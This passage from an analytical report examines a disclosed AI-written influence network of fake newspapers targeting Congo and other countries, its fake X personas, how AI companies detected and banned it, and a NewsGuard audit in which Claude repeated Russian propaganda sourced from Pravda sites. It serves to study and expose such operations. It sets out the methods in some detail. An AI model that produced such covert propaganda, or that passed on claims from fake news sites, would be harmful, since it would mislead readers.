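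UN experts had also concluded that Rwandan soldiers were fighting alongside M23, so even an accurate summary of their findings would have helped the Congolese government's case. An article could still mislead by leaving out the Congolese army's cooperation with the FDLR, the Hutu militia that Rwanda gives as its reason for intervening. The mineral deals were more open to argument, since Congolese critics doubted Congo would get enough in return. Without the texts, it is impossible to tell whether the network published lies, slanted reporting or mostly ordinary news under invented names.

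The Congo articles made up about 3.6% of the network's known output, or between five and 15 articles a week across all its sites, depending on how long they were active. Anthropic calls this a "heavy focus". It is probably more coverage than 70 real local newspapers on six continents would have given Congo, which the press outside Africa covers little. But Anthropic gives no matching figures for the United States, Brazil and France, the other countries it lists as particular targets, so the network may have published far more about one of them than about Congo.

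Reporters picked out the part that concerned their own readers. The RFI story that PressAfrik republished gives the figure for Congo, while Batista put Brazil's coming elections in the headline. Someone who read only one of these stories could think the network existed mainly to influence one country.

The figure of 318 also covers articles about Congo, whether or not people there read them. Anthropic counted them across all the network's sites, so some may have appeared in an outlet made for Brazilians or Americans. The network also had a news page for Congolese readers, which may have carried stories on other subjects that the count leaves out. Nobody has published the number of Congolese visitors to any of the sites. Journalists in the country had never heard of the operation, according to the headline of a Global Voices article listed in Tolerance.ca's *Anthropic a révélé une opération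 d'IA* (2026).

Articles for foreign readers could still have been useful to a client. A Congolese official, a mining investor or an activist in Paris might have wanted more sympathetic coverage abroad.

### The articles of 11 September 2025

On 11 September 2025, the network's websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators adjusted the tone for readers in different regions and spread the links through many coordinated X accounts. Anthropic does not say how many sites took part or what event the articles covered.

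The network had plenty of news to write about. On 5 September, UN human rights investigators reported that all sides in the Kivus had committed abuses that might amount to war crimes. On the night of 8 September, fighters of the Allied Democratic Forces, an armed group linked to Islamic State, killed more than 60 people at a funeral gathering in Ntoyo, North Kivu. The group is not part of the dispute with Rwanda, but its attacks add to the pressure on the Congolese army.

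Congo and M23 had missed an 18 August deadline for a full peace agreement and were still negotiating in Doha. On 14 September, three days after the articles appeared, they agreed on a procedure for exchanging prisoners through the Red Cross. Congolese and Rwandan officials then met in Washington on 17 and 18 September to plan action against the FDLR and the lifting of what Rwanda calls its "defensive measures". It is unclear whether the articles concerned any of these events.

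Hundreds of real newspapers publish the same Reuters or AFP dispatch almost simultaneously, often through software that posts it automatically, so near-identical articles within three minutes are not suspicious in themselves. But those newspapers normally credit the agency. The network's sites credited invented reporters, so readers could not know that the stories came from one source.

The timing is good evidence that one system published the articles. It is much weaker evidence that somebody paid for them, because software could release a story about football across the same sites just as quickly. An outsider would need to know how often the network published stories on other subjects this way to judge whether Congo received special treatment, and Anthropic describes only this case.

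We may learn more about a client from the changes in tone. Elsewhere the network rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. If it had done that here, some versions would have favoured Rwanda, and a client supporting Congo would have had little reason to pay for them. Anthropic mentions only differences in tone and says the Congo articles typically supported one government, as one would expect if somebody had ordered a message and left the agency to adapt it for each region. But most of the articles could have got their slant from their sources, if the operators were mainly rewriting Congolese or French reports that were critical of Rwanda.

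### The Congo page and its fake followers

Anthropic also found that the network's Congo news page was its most shared and most popular account on X in the early weeks. This is weak evidence of public interest, because the vast majority of the fake personas that followed the network's accounts during its first few weeks were tied to Congo. A few hundred fake accounts can quickly make one page the most popular of 70 new ones.

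Anthropic doesn't give follower or share counts, so even the most popular page may have had few followers. It also doesn't explain how the personas were "tied" to Congo. They may have listed Kinshasa as their location, displayed the Congolese flag or mainly posted about the country, but none of these would show that the person running the account was Congolese.

The page's fake followers are better evidence of what the operators wanted. Fewer than 4% of the network's articles were about Congo, yet most of the early fake followers had Congolese identities. Creating a persona and running it convincingly takes some effort, whereas another article cost a few cents. So Congo probably mattered more to the operators in the summer of 2025 than the article count suggests. One of their first clients may have had an interest in Congo.

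Anthropic does not say whether these followers were the same accounts as the network's roughly 250 commenters. If they were, the operators chose to make them Congolese. If somebody else ran them, that person may have been a client promoting coverage they had already paid for, or may have had another reason to follow the page. The operators could also have bought followers in bulk from a seller whose accounts happened to be Congolese, though that seems less likely.

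One account that followed several of the network's outlets presented itself as a Congolese civilian "digital army". The phrase suggests volunteers who defend their country online, and such people exist. Anyone on X can follow a public account without permission, so the follow does not show that the outlets' operators knew who ran the "army". The account may have been another of the network's fake personas, part of a client's own campaign, or a real Congolese activist who had found sympathetic news pages.

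Anthropic does not name the outlets the account followed, which would help show whether whoever ran it had inside knowledge. An activist could easily come across two or three sites that covered Congo, but would have no obvious reason to also follow a fake local paper for Brazilians. If the outlets had nothing in common except their hidden operator, whoever ran the account probably had inside knowledge. Immediately after mentioning the account, Anthropic repeats that it found no evidence of direction by any government.

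### A client, a volunteer or search traffic

Anthropic sounds more certain about paying clients in some statements than in others. In its description of the network, it says the operators changed political sides "based on whoever was paying at the time". In its findings on Congo, it says only that there were signals that the activity "might reflect the interests of one or more customers". It does not disclose those signals or cite a contract, an invoice or a price, and it says that the switching of sides "matches" a commercial service. Anthropic therefore seems to have inferred the payments partly from the articles, so using its statement about payment as independent evidence that someone paid for the articles would be circular.

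There are still good reasons to suspect that a client paid for the work. LKM Company is an advertising agency, and agencies work for customers. Somebody also created Congolese personas and used them to promote a Congo page, which an agency would have little reason to do unpaid. Private firms had done such work in the region before. The researchers who found the pro-Kagame network on X noted, in an article that allAfrica republished in 2024, that investigators had traced bots and websites in South Africa and Rwanda to several global public-relations firms.

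It is hard to rule out that a sympathetic volunteer produced the articles about Congo. France has a large Congolese community, and someone at the agency, or a subcontractor with access to its system, could have added them to a network built for other purposes. Claude could have written all 318 for about $13, or around four cents each. In a case in Bangladesh, Anthropic traced at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines supporting the Awami League, a party out of power, to one person who used 29 Claude accounts and some homemade software. It found no proof that the party had directed or funded the work. Someone Anthropic did not find may have paid that person, but the case shows that one determined person can produce as much political material as the LKM network published about Congo.

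A volunteer would explain the Congo articles better than the rest of the network. Few people with strong feelings about M23 would build dozens of newspapers for other countries that argued for opposing causes. The volunteer would have had to use someone else's network and have enough control over the fake accounts to make most of the early ones Congolese.

The operators may also have been trying to attract search traffic, and the links and formatting they asked for would suit that purpose. Libération's *Fausses annonces de fermetures de magasins* (2025) describes AI-generated sites that flooded Google with false news, including announcements of shop closures. But fewer people will search for news of a memorandum on coltan than will click on a story about their local supermarket closing, and advertisers generally pay much less to reach readers in Congo than readers in France or the United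 States.

The fake X accounts would also do little directly for a site's search ranking, because X tags links in posts with a request that search engines not count them. Real visitors could still click the links, but apparently few did.

The most likely explanation, however, combines search traffic with a paying client. An agency could fill 70 sites with cheap rewritten news, wait for them to rise in search rankings, and then sell space on them to customers. Most of the articles would be filler that made the sites look like newspapers, and a minority would carry a customer's message. This would explain why only a small share of the articles were about Congo, why those articles had a consistent slant and were promoted by fake accounts, and why Anthropic saw so many unrelated subjects and political positions. Anthropic says that in two of its influence cases, a working advertising or marketing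 firm ran the operation alongside ordinary commercial work, and LKM Company is presumably one of the two.

Under this arrangement, the client may not have known much about the method. Someone could have ordered "international press coverage" of the conflict and received a list of links to newspapers that seemed real. An agency in France might also have dealt with a consultant in Brussels or Kinshasa and never learned whose money it was. Forbidden Stories, investigating Russian influence work in South Africa, found that the use of intermediaries made it impossible to know whether influencers were aware of their real employer.

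Archived copies of the articles could help test these explanations. Repeated praise for the same minister or mining company would point to a particular client. If the articles just covered whatever the wire agencies were reporting, the case for search traffic would be stronger. If the Congo articles stopped suddenly while the sites kept publishing other news, that could mean a contract had ended.

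### The Congolese government

The Congolese government is an obvious suspect, because the articles supported it and it badly wanted foreign help against Rwanda. But many others stood to gain from the same message. Mining companies wanted the American deals to succeed. Businesspeople and politicians in Kinshasa could have hoped to win the president's favour by paying for flattering coverage, with or without telling him. Congolese who had lost homes or relatives in the war also had reason to want Rwanda condemned.

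Global Witness observed X accounts defending the mining magnate Dan Gertler in July 2025. He benefited from them, but that doesn't disprove his spokesperson's denial of any media campaign. Likewise, any benefit to the government from the articles doesn't prove that it paid for them.

An older fake account shows that guessing a sponsor from the content can be misleading. The account was in the name of Jossard Munima, supposedly a Congolese man, and its profile picture was a stock photograph. It advertised a local bank, Rawbank, and apparently promoted a controversial government register of mobile phones. Between those posts, Global Witness found, it attacked the group's report on Gertler's apparent evasion of sanctions. Depending on which posts they saw, a reader might have concluded that the government or the bank ran the account. It looks more like an account that worked for several customers,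 though some of them may never have paid for a post.

Anthropic found no evidence of government direction, but this does not clear the government either, because the company may not have been in a position to see such evidence. In its Iranian cases, users repeatedly named their own institutions while talking to Claude, and some of their documents carried official branding. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude prepare material for the presidency's spokesperson. The LKM operators sent standardised requests and had little reason to mention a customer, so Claude would probably have received the same prompts even if an official had ordered the coverage.

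The Rwandan press has made a broader accusation against Congo. allAfrica's *How the FDLR-Kinshasa Propaganda Against Rwanda Is Financed, Coordinated and Exported* (2026), an article from the Kigali newspaper The New Times, reports the account of Peter Kubwayo, a former FDLR fighter who has returned to Rwanda. He says that Kinshasa paid the militia to monitor Rwandan media and public figures, twist what they said and feed the results to Congolese government channels, from which some of the material reached Radio Okapi. Kubwayo was speaking in Rwanda, which has a strong interest in the story, and he describes militia members doing the work themselves, not an advertising agency in France. Even if all of it is true, his account would show only that the Congolese government was willing to pay for propaganda against Rwanda, not that it had hired LKM Company.

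Financial records would be far better evidence. All Eyes on Wagner (2026) obtained invoices for the digital tools of an influence network working for Russian intelligence in the Central African Republic. It shared the information with OpenAI, which matched the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts and suspended those accounts. According to OpenAI, the accounts were used mainly to translate and summarise press reviews about the country, and also for open-source research.

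Those invoices recorded purchases of AI tools, and Anthropic presumably has equivalent records of payments for the account it banned. The question here is which client paid the agency. That payment would appear in LKM Company's books and bank statements, which Anthropic has no power to inspect. A French court could order the company to produce them, or a former employee could leak them, but the client they name might be another intermediary.

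## September 2025 to August 2026: detection, bans and reach

Anthropic banned the network's account sometime between December 2025 and August 2026, and concluded that few real people had responded to the articles. That is probably true on X, but less certain for search engines and chatbots, which can pass on an article that nobody has shared.

### How an AI company finds an influence operation

A social media company usually notices an influence operation once its posts are circulating. The company that supplies the AI model may notice it earlier, because operators use the model to plan the campaign, choose targets and write the material. Anthropic says it trains its systems to detect signs of this work, and that this often lets it stop an operation before it gets going.

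It doesn't say what those signs are. Software could perhaps flag an account that repeatedly asked for opposite versions of the same story. A human investigator would still have to rule out a news agency or a marketing firm with honest customers, and the requests alone might not be enough to do that.

Once the operators publish an article, Anthropic can no longer follow it through its own systems and relies on press reports, data from other companies, and public material such as websites and posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the same difficulty, since operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts and seldom limit their activity to one platform.

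Anthropic says it identified the account "through ongoing investigations into influence operations in the region". It doesn't name the region, and the network targeted six continents, but it probably means central Africa or Africa as a whole. The sentence comes just after a passage about Congo, and the same report covers operations in the Central African Republic and Kenya. Tips from All Eyes on Wagner and OpenAI led Anthropic to those two operations, but Anthropic mentions no tip about LKM Company.

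If this reading is right, the Congo articles may have led to the network's detection, although they made up less than 4% of its output. The operators might have kept operating for longer if they had covered only Brazilian politics and French local news.

The first sign Anthropic describes is the near-identical articles that the sites published on 11 September 2025, which an outsider could also have spotted. Since the sites' shared deployment pointed to a single operator account, the investigators may have found some of the websites first and worked back to the customer. That would mean Anthropic's automatic monitoring had missed the operators while they filled dozens of newspapers. Anthropic's account is also consistent with the investigators starting from suspicious prompts and using the websites to confirm their suspicions.

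### When Anthropic acted

Anthropic writes that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025". This could mean that investigators noticed the articles that day, or that they later found articles published that day. Websites and X keep the dates of old posts, so investigators could have found them months later.

There is slight evidence that the network was discovered early. Anthropic knows that most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts in the first few weeks were tied to Congo. X does not show when one account started following another, so somebody may have recorded the followers in the summer or autumn of 2025. But X could have supplied the information later, or investigators could have inferred it from the order of the follower lists.

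Anthropic does not say when it banned the LKM account, although it dates at least one other ban. In June 2026 it banned an account whose users were building a platform to monitor social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The only guide to the date of the LKM ban is the period that the whole report covers, December 2025 to August 2026. If investigators did notice the network on 11 September 2025, they took at least 81 days to ban it, and possibly almost a year. Anthropic published the case one day less than a year after the articles appeared.

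Investigators may have good reason to leave an account open while they look for others connected to it, because a ban warns the operators. But the network could go on publishing in the meantime. If the sites started in July 2025, published at a steady pace and stopped with the ban, slightly more than half of the 8,913 articles would have appeared after 11 September even with the earliest possible ban, and over 80% with a ban at the end of August 2026.

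Anthropic says it disrupted the operation "early", which is surprising because the newspapers and the accounts promoting them were all in place and thousands of articles had already appeared. The surveillance platform is a better example of an early ban, because its builders were still running a pilot and Anthropic found no evidence that they had used its later stages against real targets.

Anthropic's full claim, that it acted before the network "could build an authentic audience", is more reasonable. New websites need time to rise in search results, and operators can keep a fake newspaper in reserve until they have something important to publish. But the network might never have found an audience. Anthropic observes that influence operations often fail to reach real people. In August 2026 OpenAI described a Russian campaign that had a website of copied academic work and an index of "sovereignty"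 that made Russia look good, but appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

Anthropic has not published monthly figures for real engagement with the LKM network, which would help to show what the ban achieved. If engagement was growing when Anthropic acted, the ban may have prevented something worse, but if it had stayed near zero through thousands of articles, the network was probably failing by itself.

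### After the ban

Anthropic banned the account and the organisation associated with it. It also introduced new ways to detect the operation's "behavioral signatures", patterns of use that could identify the operators if they returned under another name. It shared the network's indicators so that other companies could act on them.

None of this removed any articles, because Anthropic controls access to Claude but doesn't run the websites or X. According to the headline of Batista's article for Brazilian readers, Anthropic had taken the operation down, but Anthropic reports only bans. Only X could suspend the fake accounts, and it was up to the hosting company or the domain sellers to close the websites. Search engines could also have dropped the sites from their results, and other AI companies could have checked whether the same people were among their customers.

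It is unclear whether any of the websites or X accounts went offline. Anthropic does not say that they did, and no independent check is publicly known. A network can stay online after it is exposed. Some of the fake news sites run by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN were still active when Domino Theory reported on the French investigation, months after Graphika first exposed them.

The operators registered their domains in mid-2025. Buyers often register a domain for one year, the usual minimum, so many of the registrations may have come up for renewal in the summer of 2026. Domain records could show whether anyone renewed them. If somebody paid to renew all 70, they probably still had a use for the domains, though the renewals could also have been automatic.

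The operators could also have continued with another company's model. Their software needed articles in a fixed format, which many language models can produce, so a competent programmer could probably have switched models within days. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a similar group that came back after OpenAI wrote about it in October 2024. The operation originated in Russia, looked like the work of a marketing company, and targeted Africa and the United Kingdom. OpenAI banned more of its accounts a year later, and by then the group was also trying to use other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube.

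Being named publicly may have deterred LKM Company more than the ban did. An anonymous operator who is banned can open another account and lose very little, but an advertising agency has a name that customers can look up. This assumes that Anthropic identified the right company and that the company depends on its reputation.

### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic rated the network's reach on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Nimmo wanted a measure that investigators could use as soon as they found an operation. Investigators rarely know what the operators hoped to achieve and can't easily find out whether anyone changed their mind, so the scale measures how far the content has spread and who has repeated it.

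| Category | How far the operation has spread | Operations Anthropic placed here in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenya |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | LKM Company, Malaysia, an exiled Iranian opposition movement |
| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms | Bangladesh, Iranian state bodies, United Arab Emirates |
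| Four | Beyond social media, with amplification by mainstream media | Central African Republic |
| Five | Amplification by prominent people, such as celebrities or political candidates | None |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

Anthropic put the LKM network in Category Two because its articles appeared on its own websites and matching social media accounts, with no evidence that they had spread further. This fits Nimmo's definition of the category, since the operators used more than one platform but did not demonstrably reach more than one community (roughly, a group of people with a shared interest or identity). The 250 fake commenters could not raise the rating because they belonged to the network.

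The category is a poor measure of how many people read the articles. Anthropic put the Kenyan operation in Category One because its posts circulated only among fake accounts and local influencers on a single platform. The LKM network may have reached no more real people than the Kenyan operation did, but it ranks higher because it had websites as well as X accounts.

Anthropic also says only that "most" of the content it identified generated little observable engagement, and the remaining articles could matter a lot for the rating. If Brazilians shared one of them on X and Congolese readers shared another on Facebook, the network would have reached several communities on several platforms, which is Category Three. Shares on WhatsApp, one of the most important platforms in Congo, would be very hard for investigators to see.

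The little evidence from Congo is consistent with a low rating. The headline listed by Tolerance.ca suggests that the country's journalists had not heard of the operation, and they probably would have if the national press had widely repeated the network's stories. But a reporter could have used one of the articles without realising that the newspaper was fake.

Anthropic's rating of the Bangladeshi operation is harder to reconcile with the scale. It chose Category Three because videos matching the operation's output appeared on several channels and accounts across social media. But it found no evidence that the videos had reached an audience beyond those accounts, and Category Three requires content to spread across several communities as well as several platforms. Perhaps the channels belonged to different people with their own followers, which would justify the rating, but Anthropic does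 not say so.

The Malaysian operation also used several platforms with no evidence that it reached authentic communities, and Anthropic rated it Two. By the same standard, the Bangladeshi operation should probably have been rated Two, so its higher rating is poor evidence that it reached more people than the LKM network did.

Even a consistent rating would measure only spread. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout scale* (2020) presents not having to measure changes in people's behaviour as an advantage. For an operation that tries to go viral, spread is a reasonable substitute. But a client interested in Congolese minerals might care more about a few officials or investors than about thousands of strangers on X. The rating would stay the same if one of those officials or investors read an article and became slightly more sympathetic to Congo.

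Anthropic had recognised part of this problem in April 2025, when it wrote that operations that build relationships and join communities rather than try to go viral "suggest a need for new frameworks" in addition to the Breakout Scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, quotes this statement and proposes a framework that also considers people's individual conversations with AI and the information contained in the models themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic still rated its cases only on the Breakout Scale.

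*Impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares the Breakout Scale with several other measures, including the Impact-Risk Index, which the research group EU DisinfoLab developed to assess individual hoaxes by their virality and engagement. The LKM articles would probably have scored low on that index too, for much the same reason.

### Search engines and chatbots

Someone who reads an article found through Google may leave no like, share or comment for outsiders to see, though Google and the site's owner can count the visit. This gap in the public evidence is serious here because the operators designed their articles to improve the sites' search rankings. "Little observable engagement" could describe a site that nobody visited or one with a modest number of readers who didn't respond publicly.

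Chatbots can also repeat an article that hardly anyone has opened. Many search the web before answering and summarise what they find. If reputable outlets have written little on the subject, a fake newspaper may appear among the results, and the chatbot may treat it as a normal source. The user then reads the claim in the chatbot's words and may never look at the site. The articles could also be used to train a model, but 8,913 articles would be a tiny part of a large model's training data.

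Some publishers already write with AI tools in mind. Jordaan reports that AI-generated news sites try to rank in AI search as well as Google Discover. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm that Israel's government had hired set up a fake think tank in the United States, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute published more than 100 unsigned reports in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

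The best-known example is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news outlets for different countries. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that it has nearly 300 active sites. All three work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard found that the network published 6.3 million articles in 2025 and spread 115 false claims. At that rate, it would match the LKM network's entire known output in about 12 hours.

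In late April 2026 the researchers tested the free version of Claude on ten false claims from Russian propaganda. They asked about each claim as a neutral user, as a user who assumed it was true, and as someone trying to produce disinformation. Claude repeated the falsehood in three of the 20 answers to the first two kinds of user (15%), citing Russian state-affiliated media each time, and in two of the ten answers to the third kind. Its sources for these false answers were the Russian state broadcaster RT and three Pravda sites.

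In one answer, Claude wrongly confirmed that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying while trying to cross the river Tisza into Hungary to avoid the draft. Russian propagandists had falsely attributed the figure to Human Rights Watch, and 11 Pravda sites had spread it. Claude cited the Slovak site and a 2024 RT article that gave a figure of 45 deaths, which was accurate at the time. There may be few other pages about an invented claim this specific, which would make the sites that repeat it more likely to appear in a search.

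NewsGuard describes the result as a sharp increase, because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources only 4% of the time for similar questions in seven earlier audits. The evidence for an increase is fairly weak, because even if the true rate had stayed at 4%, three or more such answers out of 20 would occur in about one audit in 23. The 20 answers also came in pairs about the same claims, so they are less informative than 20 separate cases. The 15% applies to questions about known falsehoods, so it doesn't measure how often Claude is wrong about the news in general. In all seven earlier audits, Claude had repeated fewer false claims than any other chatbot tested.

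Still, the audit shows that a chatbot can use such sites as sources, and EU DisinfoLab has also reported that Claude referred to Pravda domains several times. Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that press coverage of the Pravda network may have made this more likely. Even articles that link to a site to expose it can raise its search ranking. Anthropic avoided this by writing the LKM sites' addresses in a form that doesn't work as a link.

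There is no public evidence that any chatbot has cited the LKM network's articles. An effect on the scale of Pravda's seems unlikely, since Pravda published about 700 times as many articles in 2025 alone and repeated the same claims across many sites. But a chatbot can find an article even when there are few others on the subject. The LKM network had 318 articles about Congo, and some may have been in languages whose newspapers rarely cover the country. A good test would be to ask chatbots about a Congolese mineral deal in one of those languages.

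Researchers with the full list of domains could ask several chatbots such questions in each of the network's languages and see whether they cited any of the sites. They would have to do this while the sites were still online or in search results. Anthropic could also check its own records for answers in which Claude had used the sites, but it does not report having done so.

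## 10 September 2026: the report and Anthropic's record of disclosures

Anthropic published the LKM case on 10 September 2026 as one of nine influence operations in a report on seven kinds of misuse. The other six kinds were hacking, surveillance, fraud, risky biological research, weapons development and *distillation* (training one AI model on another's answers). Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of secretly distilling Claude, though distillation itself is a common and legitimate technique.

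The people in these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, with one exception. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, a more powerful model, through distillation, and gave up because of its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say which model wrote the LKM articles. The earlier estimate of a few hundred dollars was for Sonnet; Haiku would have cost less and Opus more.

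Several of the other cases were more dangerous than a network of fake newspapers. A consultant, probably in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic could ban the consultant but couldn't switch off the finished system, because it runs on AI models inside Mali. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired it, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. The distillation cases were also much larger than the LKM network. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude a day, over 300 times the total number of articles the network is known to have published.

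### From one influence case to nine

Anthropic had described a commercial influence operation once before, in its first threat report, published on 23 April 2025 despite having March in its title. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operator who ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The clients had different political aims, as LKM's apparently did. A longer version of the report lists Kenyan politicians and development projects among the subjects, so someone was selling AI-run influence work on African politics before the LKM websites existed.

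That operator gave Claude a bigger role than LKM did. Claude wrote comments and decided whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a particular post. The LKM operators, as far as anyone knows, used Claude only to write and rewrite articles. The earlier personas also engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, whereas the LKM commenters mostly promoted their own network's stories. "Engaged with" is a loose phrase that could include people who never noticed that a persona had liked their post.

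The next two reports were about crime and espionage. In August, Anthropic (2025) described a hacker who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, North Koreans who had used it to get and keep jobs at American technology companies, and a criminal who sold AI-written ransomware for $400 to $1,200. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) promised to publish more such reports regularly. The November report covered a single hacking campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, lists government agencies, large technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers as targets. The hackers got into a small number of them. In February 2026, Anthropic published its first accusations about distillation.

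By September 2026 Anthropic was naming more of the organisations involved. It named LKM Company, the Istanbul firm behind the Malaysian platform, several Iranian state institutions and all seven Chinese AI companies, whereas its first report had not named the influence operator or any of that operator's clients. It also published many indicators for anyone to use. In August 2025 it had mentioned sharing such indicators only with the authorities and other companies' safety teams.

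The operations were bigger too. The Malaysian platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts, roughly ten times as many as the operator in the first report. But the increase from one influence case to nine doesn't show that such operations had become nine times as common, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish and may have been looking harder. It may also have changed how it chose them, since it called its 2025 examples representative of broader patterns but said its 2026 examples were not typical.

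### The nine operations compared

| Operator | Main target | Breakout category | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking media coordinator in Bangui, linked to Russian intelligence | Central African Republic | Four | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner |
| LKM Company, France | United States, Brazil, France, Congo | Two | Its own investigations |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Istanbul | Voters in Malaysia | Two | Its own detection systems |
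| Four people producing material for Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's worldwide audience | None given | Its own detection systems |
| Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Iranians and foreign audiences | Three | Its own investigations |
| One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh | Rural supporters of the Awami League | Three | Its own investigations |
| People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK | Iranians at home and abroad | Two | Its own investigations |
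| One unidentified person, probably in Kenya | Kenyan public | One | Tip from OpenAI |
| One person linked to United Arab Emirates officials | Opinion on the Muslim Brotherhood and the war in Sudan | Three | Its own investigations |

Outside tips led Anthropic to only two of the nine operations, and both were in Africa. With so few cases this could easily be chance, but it could also mean that Anthropic is worse at spotting African campaigns without tips from people who follow the local politics.

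The operation in the Central African Republic, Congo's northern neighbour, received the highest rating because it was on the radio. Its operator supplied daily material to Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in Bangui. All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. The operator also got Russian material onto the national broadcaster by giving places on a Russian journalism course in exchange for airtime. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which of the station's staff to keep or dismiss.

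The radio station already had listeners when Claude began writing for it, though a station costs far more to run than a website. LKM had to find readers for 70 unknown newspapers. According to Anthropic, the operations with the widest real reach were those in which state media distributed the material.

A case that OpenAI reported in February 2026 supports the same conclusion. A user linked to Rybar, the pro-Kremlin media team, had generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X, each on a different account. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 on an account with 827. Six posts are a small sample, but the same model wrote them all in response to the same prompt, so the difference in views is hard to attribute to the writing.

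In Kenya, one person asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The person also used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. An AI company that saw only a few of these requests could easily have mistaken the whole account for ordinary marketing, and could have made the same mistake about an advertising agency like LKM.

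OpenAI's tip to Anthropic concerned "recidivist" activity, which presumably means that someone OpenAI had banned had come back. Anthropic then found the Kenyan operation on Claude. A banned operator can switch to another company's model, so a warning between companies can be more useful than the original ban. Anthropic shared the LKM indicators with other companies for this reason, but none of them is known to have reported finding the same operators.

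### How OpenAI, Google and Meta report such cases

OpenAI publishes more often than Anthropic, and some of its reports cover only one or two operations. After a long report in February 2026, OpenAI released *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June, about two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* followed in August, and another report in October. Anthropic published nothing comparable on influence operations between November 2025 and September 2026. If it banned the LKM account in December 2025, people in Congo had to wait more than eight months to learn about the network.

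The closest African comparison is "No Bell", a case in OpenAI's February report. Meta tipped off OpenAI about it. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles and posts about sub-Saharan Africa that mostly praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the purpose was to annoy Donald Trump's team.

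Some of the posts appeared on Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. These pages attracted few followers; one had about 3,000 when Meta removed it, and three new ones had almost none. The long articles did better because real African news sites published them, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an invented scholar with a supposed doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four. LKM, which used 70 invented newspapers, is not known to have placed articles in outlets that already had readers.

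OpenAI also showed how it had checked Godsin's identity. It searched Norway's national research database and the university's library and found no trace of him. Readers can repeat these searches in a few minutes. His photograph matched one on a Russian legal networking site, where it belonged to a law student in St Petersburg. Anthropic says LKM's reporters didn't exist but doesn't describe any searches.

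The most likely explanation of LKM's Congo articles is that cheap general news provided cover for a client's message. The same report describes a similar case, in which six Facebook pages posed as Argentine news outlets and published short general news items. Some also carried articles about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, whom the operation was defending. A for-hire operator in Pakistan did part of the work. The case shows that such arrangements exist, but it is not evidence of who paid LKM.

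OpenAI also reported that the Rybar user's plans for campaigns in Africa included an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000 for the most ambitious one. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the plans, so the budget may only be what Rybar hoped to charge.

The October report describes the most successful operation OpenAI had disrupted, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark". Russian operatives apparently controlled a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and hired local people to work for it. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), these employees seem to have done their research in good faith, and much of what the centre published was probably their own work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind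 "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five, its first at that level. An Iranian operation described in the same report placed almost 100 articles under false names.

The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Investigators can learn from such reports what the operators were trying to do, although people have a reason to exaggerate their success to a boss. Anthropic describes no such reports from LKM, whose prompts were standard requests for articles.

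Google and Meta can see different things because they run the platforms where the material appears. In its regular bulletins, Google usually reports how many YouTube channels it closed in each campaign and what the videos were about, but explains little about how it identified the operators. It has also reported on attempts to copy its AI models. Meta has typically reported how many accounts and pages it removed, how many people followed them, and how much the operators spent on advertising.

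Public indicators can help another company years later. In 2023 Meta published a spreadsheet of indicators for Spamouflage, a large Chinese network. OpenAI linked to that spreadsheet in February 2026, when it noticed new posts attacking Japan's prime minister on some of the websites Spamouflage had used. For the LKM network, X would be the obvious source of missing information, such as where the operators logged in and how many real people saw their posts, but X isn't known to have published anything.

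### Checking a company's account of its own logs

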